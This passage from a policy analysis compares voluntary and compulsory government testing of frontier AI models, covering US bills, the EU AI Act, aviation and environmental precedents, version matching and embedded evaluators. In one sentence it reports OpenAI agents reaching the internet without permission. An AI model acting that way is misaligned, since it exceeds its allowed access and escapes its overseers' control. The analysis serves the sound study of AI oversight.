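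Under their proposal, the developer gives CAISI the model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concludes that the model would expose infrastructure, governments or businesses to cyberattack, it tells CISA, the government's cyber defence agency. CISA's director then decides whether a specific significant incident is likely to happen imminently, which is the legal test for using extra powers. If so, the director can use the existing federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help public bodies and private firms find and fix weaknesses in their networks before the model is released.

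Ball and Frazier give developers two main reasons to agree to voluntary testing. A company that skipped it would badly damage its reputation if a wave of cyberattacks followed, or if it launched a model days before an election and people blamed the model for tampering with the results. Voluntary cooperation is also the most likely way to avoid a mandate. Their conditions are that the period be specific and limited, that CAISI base its conclusions on publicly disclosed, objective evaluations, and that CISA guard the information as carefully as it guards reports from security researchers. Without that protection, companies will conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

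This scheme is attractive because a finding can do some good even if nobody stops the launch. A county water authority, for example, could use three weeks' warning. But the scheme works better for hacking than for biology, because no fund can protect people against a new pathogen in that time.

The legal trigger is a weak point because a new model may make thousands of attacks somewhat more likely without making any specific one imminent. Ball and Frazier think that publicly releasing a model with greater hacking skill would probably qualify, but a cautious CISA lawyer could disagree. The incentive for developers to take part is also fragile. Ball and Frazier argue that existing law gives the president little power to impose a mandate, so the threat developers fear would have to come from a new act of Congress, and the bills now before Congress would keep testing optional.

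Four weeks later, the June executive order allowed up to 30 days, more than Ball and Frazier had asked for, but it classified the benchmark they wanted the government to disclose.

### Paying for candour

Fines can give developers a reason to hide weaknesses. Suppose a developer knows of a weakness that testers have a 30% chance of finding without its help, and the law imposes a $10 million fine for any such weakness, however it comes to light. Reporting it costs $10 million, while keeping quiet costs $3 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. In a voluntary scheme with no fines, the developer pays nothing either way. It will report the weakness if it wants help, but otherwise has no particular reason to.

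If the law keeps the fine but waives it for anything the developer reports first, reporting costs nothing, while silence still costs $3 million on average. The waiver makes reporting worth *qF* to the developer, where *F* is the fine and *q* is the chance of discovery. Without a fine, that reward is zero. A penalty with an exemption therefore rewards candour most, though the defenders are right that penalties can discourage it.

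American aviation has used such an exemption for half a century. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, the same misunderstanding had nearly caused a United Airlines flight to crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but soon concluded that pilots would be more open with somebody who could not punish them. In 1976 NASA, which has no authority over pilots, began collecting the reports.

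A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA within ten days. NASA removes the names and shares the lesson. The FAA may not use the report to punish the pilot. If it learns of the mistake another way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year recently.

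Pilots value this immunity because the FAA can take away their licences. NASA's reports add to what officials learn through compulsory rules about who may fly, which aircraft may carry passengers and which accidents an operator must report, but they do not replace those rules.

CAISI's role resembles NASA's in aviation reporting, since developers can talk to it without fear of a fine. Congress could preserve that by giving the power to punish to a different agency. As in aviation, the House bill that would establish CAISI in law would stop regulators from using what companies share, but it would not create the federal safety duties that make immunity worth having. Anonymity would also be harder to arrange for AI, because a detailed report of a flaw in a leading model could come from only a handful of companies, while an aviation report could come from any of hundreds of thousands of pilots.

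### Confessing to pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency makes companies a similar offer. If a firm discovers a violation through its own routine checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine altogether. The firm may still have to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, and repeat violations do not qualify.

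Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed their own violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their legal compliance and environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were right to shift enforcement away from these firms.

This is encouraging for voluntary testing, but with a qualification. In the 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer toxic releases from abnormal events, and of lighter scrutiny, at facilities with clean records, but no such evidence at facilities with more troubled histories. If AI developers behave similarly, volunteering is a good sign in a company that already has a good record, but we can infer little from it about a company without one. Every firm in the study was also legally required to follow the rules it admitted breaking, and inspectors might have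 caught the violations anyway.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to improve itself without penalties. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public that viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the Union Carbide disaster in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A firm could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. When two business researchers studied the results, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

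*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) covers 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the level expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Responsible Care had 130 member firms in the sample in 1990 and 160 by 1996. Because the members were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

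Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the programme. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their parts of the industry. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so they are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. But no version of the analysis showed that it helped members improve.

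The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period, and progress among non-members sped up after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to firms that had not joined. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, and that the codes covered more than emissions.

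Responsible Care is a poor match for government testing in one important respect. It did not require outsiders to inspect members' plants, whereas CAISI and UK AISI attack the models themselves and find real flaws. The White House accord of September 2026 is closer to Responsible Care, although it does call for outside auditors. The study raises more concern about treating participation as a sign of trustworthiness. The dirtiest firms had the most to gain from the programme's reputation, and a developer with an alarming model may likewise value an announcement that the government has tested it.

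A federal law required chemical plants to report their emissions, and without it no one could have checked the industry's progress. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of those industries for now, because no comparable law requires developers to publish what their models can do.

The programme later became stricter. A spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that by 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since argued that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have third parties check on members.

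The nuclear power industry is a more encouraging precedent for defenders of voluntary schemes. King and Lenox cite research crediting the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Like the AI industry, nuclear power had few companies. But regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish a plant that ignored its peers. The institute twice gave its assessment to the commission, and one of those cases ended with a shutdown order.

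### What a mandate could not obtain

Some benefits of voluntary testing depend on a willing developer. A law can require OpenAI to submit a model, but it can't make the company's engineers suggest where to look for weaknesses or quickly rebuild a test version to try the testers' ideas. A developer's decision to volunteer also provides some information about the model. And Britain has little prospect of compelling an American company to hand over an unreleased model stored on computers in the United States, so without voluntary access, UK AISI may have no access before release.

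Voluntary testing also let governments start sooner. American and British testers were working on unreleased models in 2024, and the experience made them better at it. A government that had waited for a statute would have begun with staff who had never attacked a leading developer's safeguards.

Other benefits need confidentiality, which a statute can provide more reliably than an agreement. Companies share design documents and known weaknesses when they trust officials not to leak them. Meserole, who defends voluntary channels, asked Congress for clearer guidance on when the public might get to see information that companies volunteer, and on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share with one another.

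Learning from voluntary testing depends on skilled staff and steady funding. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems because no state can fully replicate the expertise, resources and access required. It wants a stronger CAISI to provide them. Congress can fund skilled testers whether or not it requires developers to work with them.

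Candour about weaknesses depends on protection from penalties, which pilots and polluters have under compulsory rules. Terms can also stay flexible when participation is compulsory, as long as the law lets an agency choose the tests and revise them quickly. That condition is hard to meet, because agencies can be slow, and one that had to consult on every change would lose much of the speed that CAISI has now.

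A mandate might still damage cooperation that a law cannot require. If a finding can delay a launch, a company has more reason to send a lawyer to the weekly meeting, and the lawyer may advise the engineers to say less. Nobody has measured how much cooperation AI testing would lose this way. The environmental evidence suggests the loss need not be total, because firms under binding rules still came forward. OpenAI has written about working with Congress on mandatory national AI safety requirements, so at least one of the two companies behind the 2025 work does not seem to think legal duties and close cooperation are incompatible.

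## What compulsory testing and stricter voluntary terms would change

A law that made testing compulsory would end a developer's right to refuse. Its wording would determine whether testers also got the right version of a model, enough time with it and some say over what happened next. By December 2026, the texts to examine included two bills by one American senator, an older bipartisan bill and a European legal power already in force.

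### Senator Warner's two bills

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

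Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. He thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and wanted a role for "independent judges". The bill did not yet have a number. Two days later, Warner promised to keep pushing it but expected Congress to be away until after the November election (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

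Warner had introduced a narrower bill, S. 5061, on 21 July. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a company to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill went to Cruz's committee, and PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents* still lists it there.

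### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Exactly a year before Warner's attempt, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill with broader powers of access. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part. It covers any system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A developer would have to hand over the system's code, weights and training data on request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

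In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters story cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

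In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had turned their discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, which relies on audits. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an independent audit every year. The auditors would probably be private firms. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an earlier draft would have had CAISI license the auditors, and some in the industry objected to what they called an aggressive auditing regime.

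### Europe's power to demand a model

The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission compel access to general-purpose AI models. *Article 92* allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if it can't tell from documents whether the company is obeying the Act, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access. The power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Article 92*.

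More detailed rules followed eight days later. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, weights and any level of access that the company gives its own employees. The company may not impose restrictions that would materially hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful because a developer that could read the testers' questions could train its next model to do well on them.

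It is unclear whether the Commission has used the power, which was only four months old in December 2026.

| | Warner, September 2026 | Warner, July 2026 | Hawley–Blumenthal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | AI Safety Board | NSA | Department of Energy | AI Office or experts it appoints |
| When developers must give access | At least 45 days before release | At least 21 days before release | On request | On request |
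| What can follow a bad result | Action under enforceable standards | Advice that the developer may ignore | A report to the developer and advice to Congress | Fines or urgent measures, if the developer broke the Act |
| Status | Blocked in the Senate | In committee | Sponsors seeking a vote | In force |

### Who takes part and which models count

Compulsory testing would help most with the problem of developers withholding models. In the hypothetical market of 100 models, developers withheld 22, most of them dangerous, and an effective legal duty to submit models would require them to submit all 22. But any such law must define which models it covers, and developers can then make choices that keep their models outside that definition.

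The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training, when it doesn't yet know whether the model is dangerous, so it can't use bad test results to claim an exemption. It could still keep a training run just under the limit. The limit also misses smaller models with dangerous capabilities. The energy secretary could change the limit only if Congress approved the change in a resolution that became law.

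Warner's July bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. This definition describes the models that matter, but a new board would have to develop tests to determine which models meet it, and companies could contest the need to register a model. A developer that would once have refused a test might now argue that the bill doesn't cover its model, and developers with the most to hide would press this argument hardest.

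Under the European power, the Commission, not the developer, chooses which models to evaluate. Officials may look hardest at companies already in trouble, or at models that an outside expert happened to notice. Their findings would then be informative about those models but not representative of the market.

Models that a company uses only in-house are harder to cover. Warner's bills tie the timing of access to a release, as the June executive order does. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban on deployment also misses in-house models, because it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. The bill's duty to hand over materials may cover them, since a company becomes a covered developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. However, the run must be for a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company could argue that this excludes a model it never plans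 to sell.

Incident reporting might help more than testing with in-house models. In May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. If Warner's September bill had been law and that episode had counted as an incident, officials would have received a report by the end of June.

In principle, compulsory testing would also apply to foreign companies that want American customers. A Chinese developer would be reluctant to give its weights to the NSA, and might leave the American market instead. If it then published the weights, Americans could still download the model, and government testers would get it on the same day as everyone else.

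### Which version, and how many days

Warner's July bill requires the developer to supply the model's weights and the files and software needed to run it. Testers could then retrain the model to remove its refusals, which few testers can do now, and compare their copy with the one on sale. But the testing provisions do not require this comparison, and they leave open whether a large update counts as a new model. A developer could submit a well-behaved version, launch it, and change it a month later.

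The bills set a minimum time for access, whereas the June executive order sets a maximum. Suppose testers found a serious problem on day 20 and the company took a week to retrain the model. A 45-day period would leave 18 days to check the repair, compared with three under the order. Under the 21-day minimum, the company could launch before it finished retraining.

In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding points out further gaps in the July bill. Release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and the bill has no process for settling disagreements about the results. If the agency is understaffed, the 21 days could run out after it has run only a few standard benchmarks, and the developer would still have met its obligation.

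The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also has a staffing problem. It calls for testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers but, as the blog post *Review* (2025) notes, provides no new funding. A duty to submit would make this problem worse at first, because developers would have to submit models they used to withhold. If CAISI can complete about two evaluations a month and a law sends it four models a month, it must either halve the work on each or leave half of them untested. Officials would then choose which models to neglect, and outsiders would need to know how they chose.

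### What happens to the result

The public would learn little from these laws. The Hawley–Blumenthal tests would be classified. The developer would get a formal report, and Congress would get a yearly plan summarising the outcomes. That would improve on the present arrangement for legislators, but not for a hospital manager choosing a model. Warner's July bill would create a public register of frontier models in which companies attest that they submitted each one to the NSA. The manager could then find out whether the NSA had received a model, but not what the NSA found.

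Compulsory testing does not necessarily lead to compulsory repairs. Under the July bill, the NSA would share guidance "to inform voluntary vendor actions". King & Spalding call this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done very badly in testing. The energy secretary could recommend measures to Congress ranging from licensing to nationalisation, but could not block a model's release because of its score.

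Warner's September bill has more force because its board could enforce its standards. The Commission can also take temporary measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. But it needs preliminary grounds to believe that the company has broken the AI Act, so a test showing that a model is dangerous is not enough if the developer has followed the rules.

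Giving testers the power to stop a release makes their mistakes more serious. The test in the hypothetical market flagged 16 dangerous models and 4 safe ones. If a flag only prompts a conversation, the developers of the 4 safe models lose a few days. If it blocks the release, they could lose months of sales, and they would need a quick way to appeal. Cruz's interest in independent judges is therefore reasonable. He also said he was still working on a bill about catastrophic AI risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call. For now, the government can block a model without going to a judge first. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that officials have been using legally questionable powers that were never designed for advanced AI, and have denied the affected companies due process. It says Congress should fix this soon. Warner and four Democratic colleagues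 made a similar complaint in August about unpredictable oversight and opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

Stronger consequences could also make developers less candid with testers, as defenders of voluntary testing warn. A law could limit this effect by punishing concealment more heavily than bad results.

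### Whether either side can still walk away

Under Warner's July bill, a developer that could lawfully end its cooperation last year would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model was on sale without the NSA's guidance. Selling a model 21 days early would bring a fine of at least $2.1 million, which a leading developer might well pay to launch before a rival. It might also avoid the fine, because the attorney general would first have to give it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the NSA. By then customers may have used the model for weeks, or downloaded weights that nobody can recall. The Hawley–Blumenthal fine is ten times as large and has no grace period.

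The government could still lose interest. Warner's September bill puts its board in the Commerce Department, where CAISI has had three names and several directors. The July bill gives board members terms of up to three years and strict conflict-of-interest rules, but lets the commerce secretary choose many of them. The board must include experts who work for AI developers. These experts would know the models well and couldn't vote on matters that directly benefited their employers, but the board would not be independent of the industry in the usual sense.

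In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and others in asking senators for audits to be both mandatory and independent. They were right to ask for both, because a commerce secretary could suppress the results of compulsory tests too.

Compulsory testing in the United States would do little for British testers, who would still need American companies to consent and the American government to allow it. It could even leave them worse off. If the law gave the American government the first 45 days to test a model, and the government asked companies not to share the model until it had finished, the UK AI Security Institute would have no time to test it before launch.

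### California's approach to company claims

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies a role in checking the claims. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), explains that the law takes this approach because AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

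If a company publicly commits to a method for managing risk, outsiders can ask whether it followed that method, including for models still in development. A false claim is then a fault in itself. A law that only requires companies to submit models for government testing may leave no published claim to check the results against.

Checking companies' claims is harder than collecting them. A company might claim that its safeguards block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. To check this, an outsider needs access to the safeguards and the test questions, a way to tell whether the company chose questions that made it look good, and enough skill to attack the system in ways the company did not try. The company's own report is not enough. Singer and colleagues conclude that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough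 information about serious incidents. A year after passing the law, the state could therefore collect claims but still lacked much of what it needed to test them.

There may not be many independent people to do the testing. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group and co-wrote the "kick the tires" proposal, now works at OpenAI. Nothing suggests this affected the report, but it shows how quickly experts move to the companies. When the European Commission appoints an outside expert, it considers any contracts the expert has had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. A strict version of that rule would protect independence but shrink an already small pool of testers.

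### Committing before the results are in

Some of these changes don't require legislation. Before training a model, a developer could promise to submit every model above a stated threshold. This would reduce selection among models, because the developer wouldn't yet know which ones had dangerous capabilities. A threshold based on computing power suits this purpose better than the executive order's classified cyber threshold, because a developer can estimate computing power before training but learns whether a model meets the cyber threshold only after a test.

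A company's promise to submit its models for testing should cover those it plans to keep in-house, and should set a date or stage of training by which testers get access. Otherwise the company could technically keep the promise by submitting every model just before launch.

A developer that expects trouble can decline to make the promise, so some of the selection is then between companies instead of between models. This is still an improvement, because outsiders can see which companies have signed and ask the others why they haven't. The main drawback is that testers receive many models that turn out to be harmless. Developers also give up flexibility, and some would split a project into smaller runs to stay below the threshold. Without a law, a company's main reason to keep the promise is concern for its reputation, though a company that broke a public promise might also face claims that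 it had misled its customers.

### A register that includes the untested

CAISI could keep a public list of major models showing whether it tested each one before release, tested it afterwards, asked for it and was refused, or had no staff available to test it. Warner's July bill proposes a less informative register, in which companies would list public models and attest to submitting them.

The reasons matter because they tell the public how to interpret a missing test. Suppose ten models went untested, six because CAISI was short of staff and four because their developers withheld them. In the hypothetical market, 20% of all models were dangerous and 64% of the withheld ones were. If the staff shortage had nothing to do with danger, a customer who saw only that a model was untested would put its risk at

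0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 64% ≈ 38%.

If the register gave the reasons, the customer would put the chance of a problem at 20% for six of the models and 64% for the other four. Developers with nothing to hide would no longer share the suspicion that falls on the others, and the others could no longer hide among them. This would restore some of the pressure to disclose that is lost when the reasons go unstated.

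Companies would object that an entry for an unreleased model reveals their plans to competitors. Delaying such entries, or publishing only a count of in-house models, would address much of that objection. Attackers might also use the list to find products that officials had not examined. CAISI would also have to be willing to record a refusal by a company whose cooperation it will soon need, which may be the hardest problem to avoid.

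### Matching versions and testing again

Testers can prove that a tested model is the one on sale by using a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the model's weights would almost certainly change the string. Testers would calculate the string for the weights they examined, and an inspector would later calculate it for the weights on the company's servers. A match would rule out the kind of selection in which a developer tests several versions and sells a different one.

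The method needs access to the weights, or at least an inspector on the premises. It covers only the weights, so the company could replace the filters or connect the model to new tools without changing the string. Compressing the weights to save money would change the string but might hardly affect the model's behaviour. A full check would need separate records for the filters, instructions and tools.

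Testers without the weights could instead keep a secret set of questions and compare the answers before and after launch. Suppose they have 200 questions and each version always answers a given question the same way. If a substitute version answers 5% of questions differently, the chance that it matches on all 200 is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000. If it differs on only one question in a thousand, the chance is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. The comparison would catch a wholesale substitution but would usually miss a small change, such as one that affects only questions about a particular virus. Real models' answers also vary at random, so testers would have to allow for some differences even when the model hasn't changed.

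Matching becomes less useful once the company updates its product, so the agreement should also require new tests after major changes. This would reduce the selection effect that arises when a company submits a model only once, at a time when the model performs well. But if six developers each made four major changes a year, retesting would take up all 24 evaluations that CAISI seems able to complete in that time. The parties would also disagree about which changes count as major.

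Retesting a random sample of updates would cost less than retesting all of them. If testers chose a quarter of updates by lottery, a developer that shipped four bad updates would have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of having at least one retested, though a developer that shipped only one would have a 75% chance of avoiding a retest. Because neither the company nor the officials would pick the sample, the results would also be a fair guide to updates in general.

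### A right to publish

Testers and developers could agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they are. This would reduce the selection effect that leads the public to hear mostly good news. The agreement has to come before the test, because afterwards the developer knows whether it has reason to oppose publication.

A workable clause might set a deadline for publishing the report, such as 30 days after launch, and let the company remove only trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The report would show where each removal was made and whether it affected a conclusion. An outside referee could settle disputes within a few days. If results must stay classified, the testers could still publish the model version, the test dates, their level of access and a statement that they had given a classified assessment to named agencies.

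Publishing test results may deter developers who expect bad ones, and those who still take part may share fewer of their own doubts. In Britain this risk seems tolerable, since OpenAI kept giving the UK institute models after unflattering reports. In the United States the larger obstacle may be the government. A right to publish would make little difference to CAISI, which has stopped publishing its research. The agreement would have to require CAISI to publish by a set date, and someone other than its superiors would need standing to complain if it missed that date.

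### Rewards for taking part

Governments can also try to attract developers that now stay away by offering benefits for taking part. They could prefer tested models when they buy software, share classified warnings about foreign hackers with participants, or give participants some protection against lawsuits.

Rewards attract the safer developers first. Suppose submitting a model would cost five developers the equivalent of $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million and $16 million. The developer with the most dangerous model faces the highest cost because it has the most to lose from a bad result. A reward worth $5 million brings in three developers, and one worth $10 million brings in four. The developer whose model most needs testing won't submit it until the reward exceeds $16 million. A foreign company with no hope of American contracts may refuse any reward.

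Larger rewards also make volunteering weaker evidence of safety, because they give companies another reason to volunteer. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which attracted the dirtier firms, had this problem. Governments can reduce it by rewarding companies for publishing the results rather than for taking part in the test. Without any new law, a hospital system or ministry that buys AI could also require suppliers by contract to disclose whether a government tested the version being bought and what it found.

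Rewards also create a political risk, because an official who can grant one can threaten to withdraw it for reasons unrelated to safety. If the rewards are large enough, no serious developer can refuse them, and testing becomes compulsory in practice without the procedures and appeals that a good statute would provide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began trying deeper voluntary access for outside testers. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work full-time at the bank they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

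OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four groups, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

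These arrangements address several weaknesses that Warner's bills do not. An evaluator who works inside the company for months can learn that a model exists before anyone plans to release it, see several versions, and ask staff why they chose one. The company has much less opportunity to prepare a flattering sample. Anthropic's offer of employee-like access also resembles what the European Commission can now demand by law, which suggests the European rules are workable.

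METR's staff lack two protections that bank examiners have. A bank cannot send its examiners home, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change its conduct. Anthropic can presumably end its arrangement with METR, and OpenAI helps decide which questions its assessors ask. METR's researchers were already worried about future invitations when they wrote about the Hugging Face attack, and more valuable access gives them more to lose.

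METR is also embedded at both companies, so it can compare them better than almost anyone, but the public would depend heavily on one small organisation's judgment and on its good relations with the two developers. The evaluators are not government officials, so what they learn reaches CAISI or the UK institute only if somebody passes it on.

By early December the Anthropic arrangement had been public for seven weeks and OpenAI's for about three. The first serious disagreement over a redaction or a delay will be better evidence of how well they work than the written terms are. Both companies could make such disagreements easier to judge by letting evaluators disclose, in every report, how many passages the company removed, how long it asked them to wait, and which access requests it refused.
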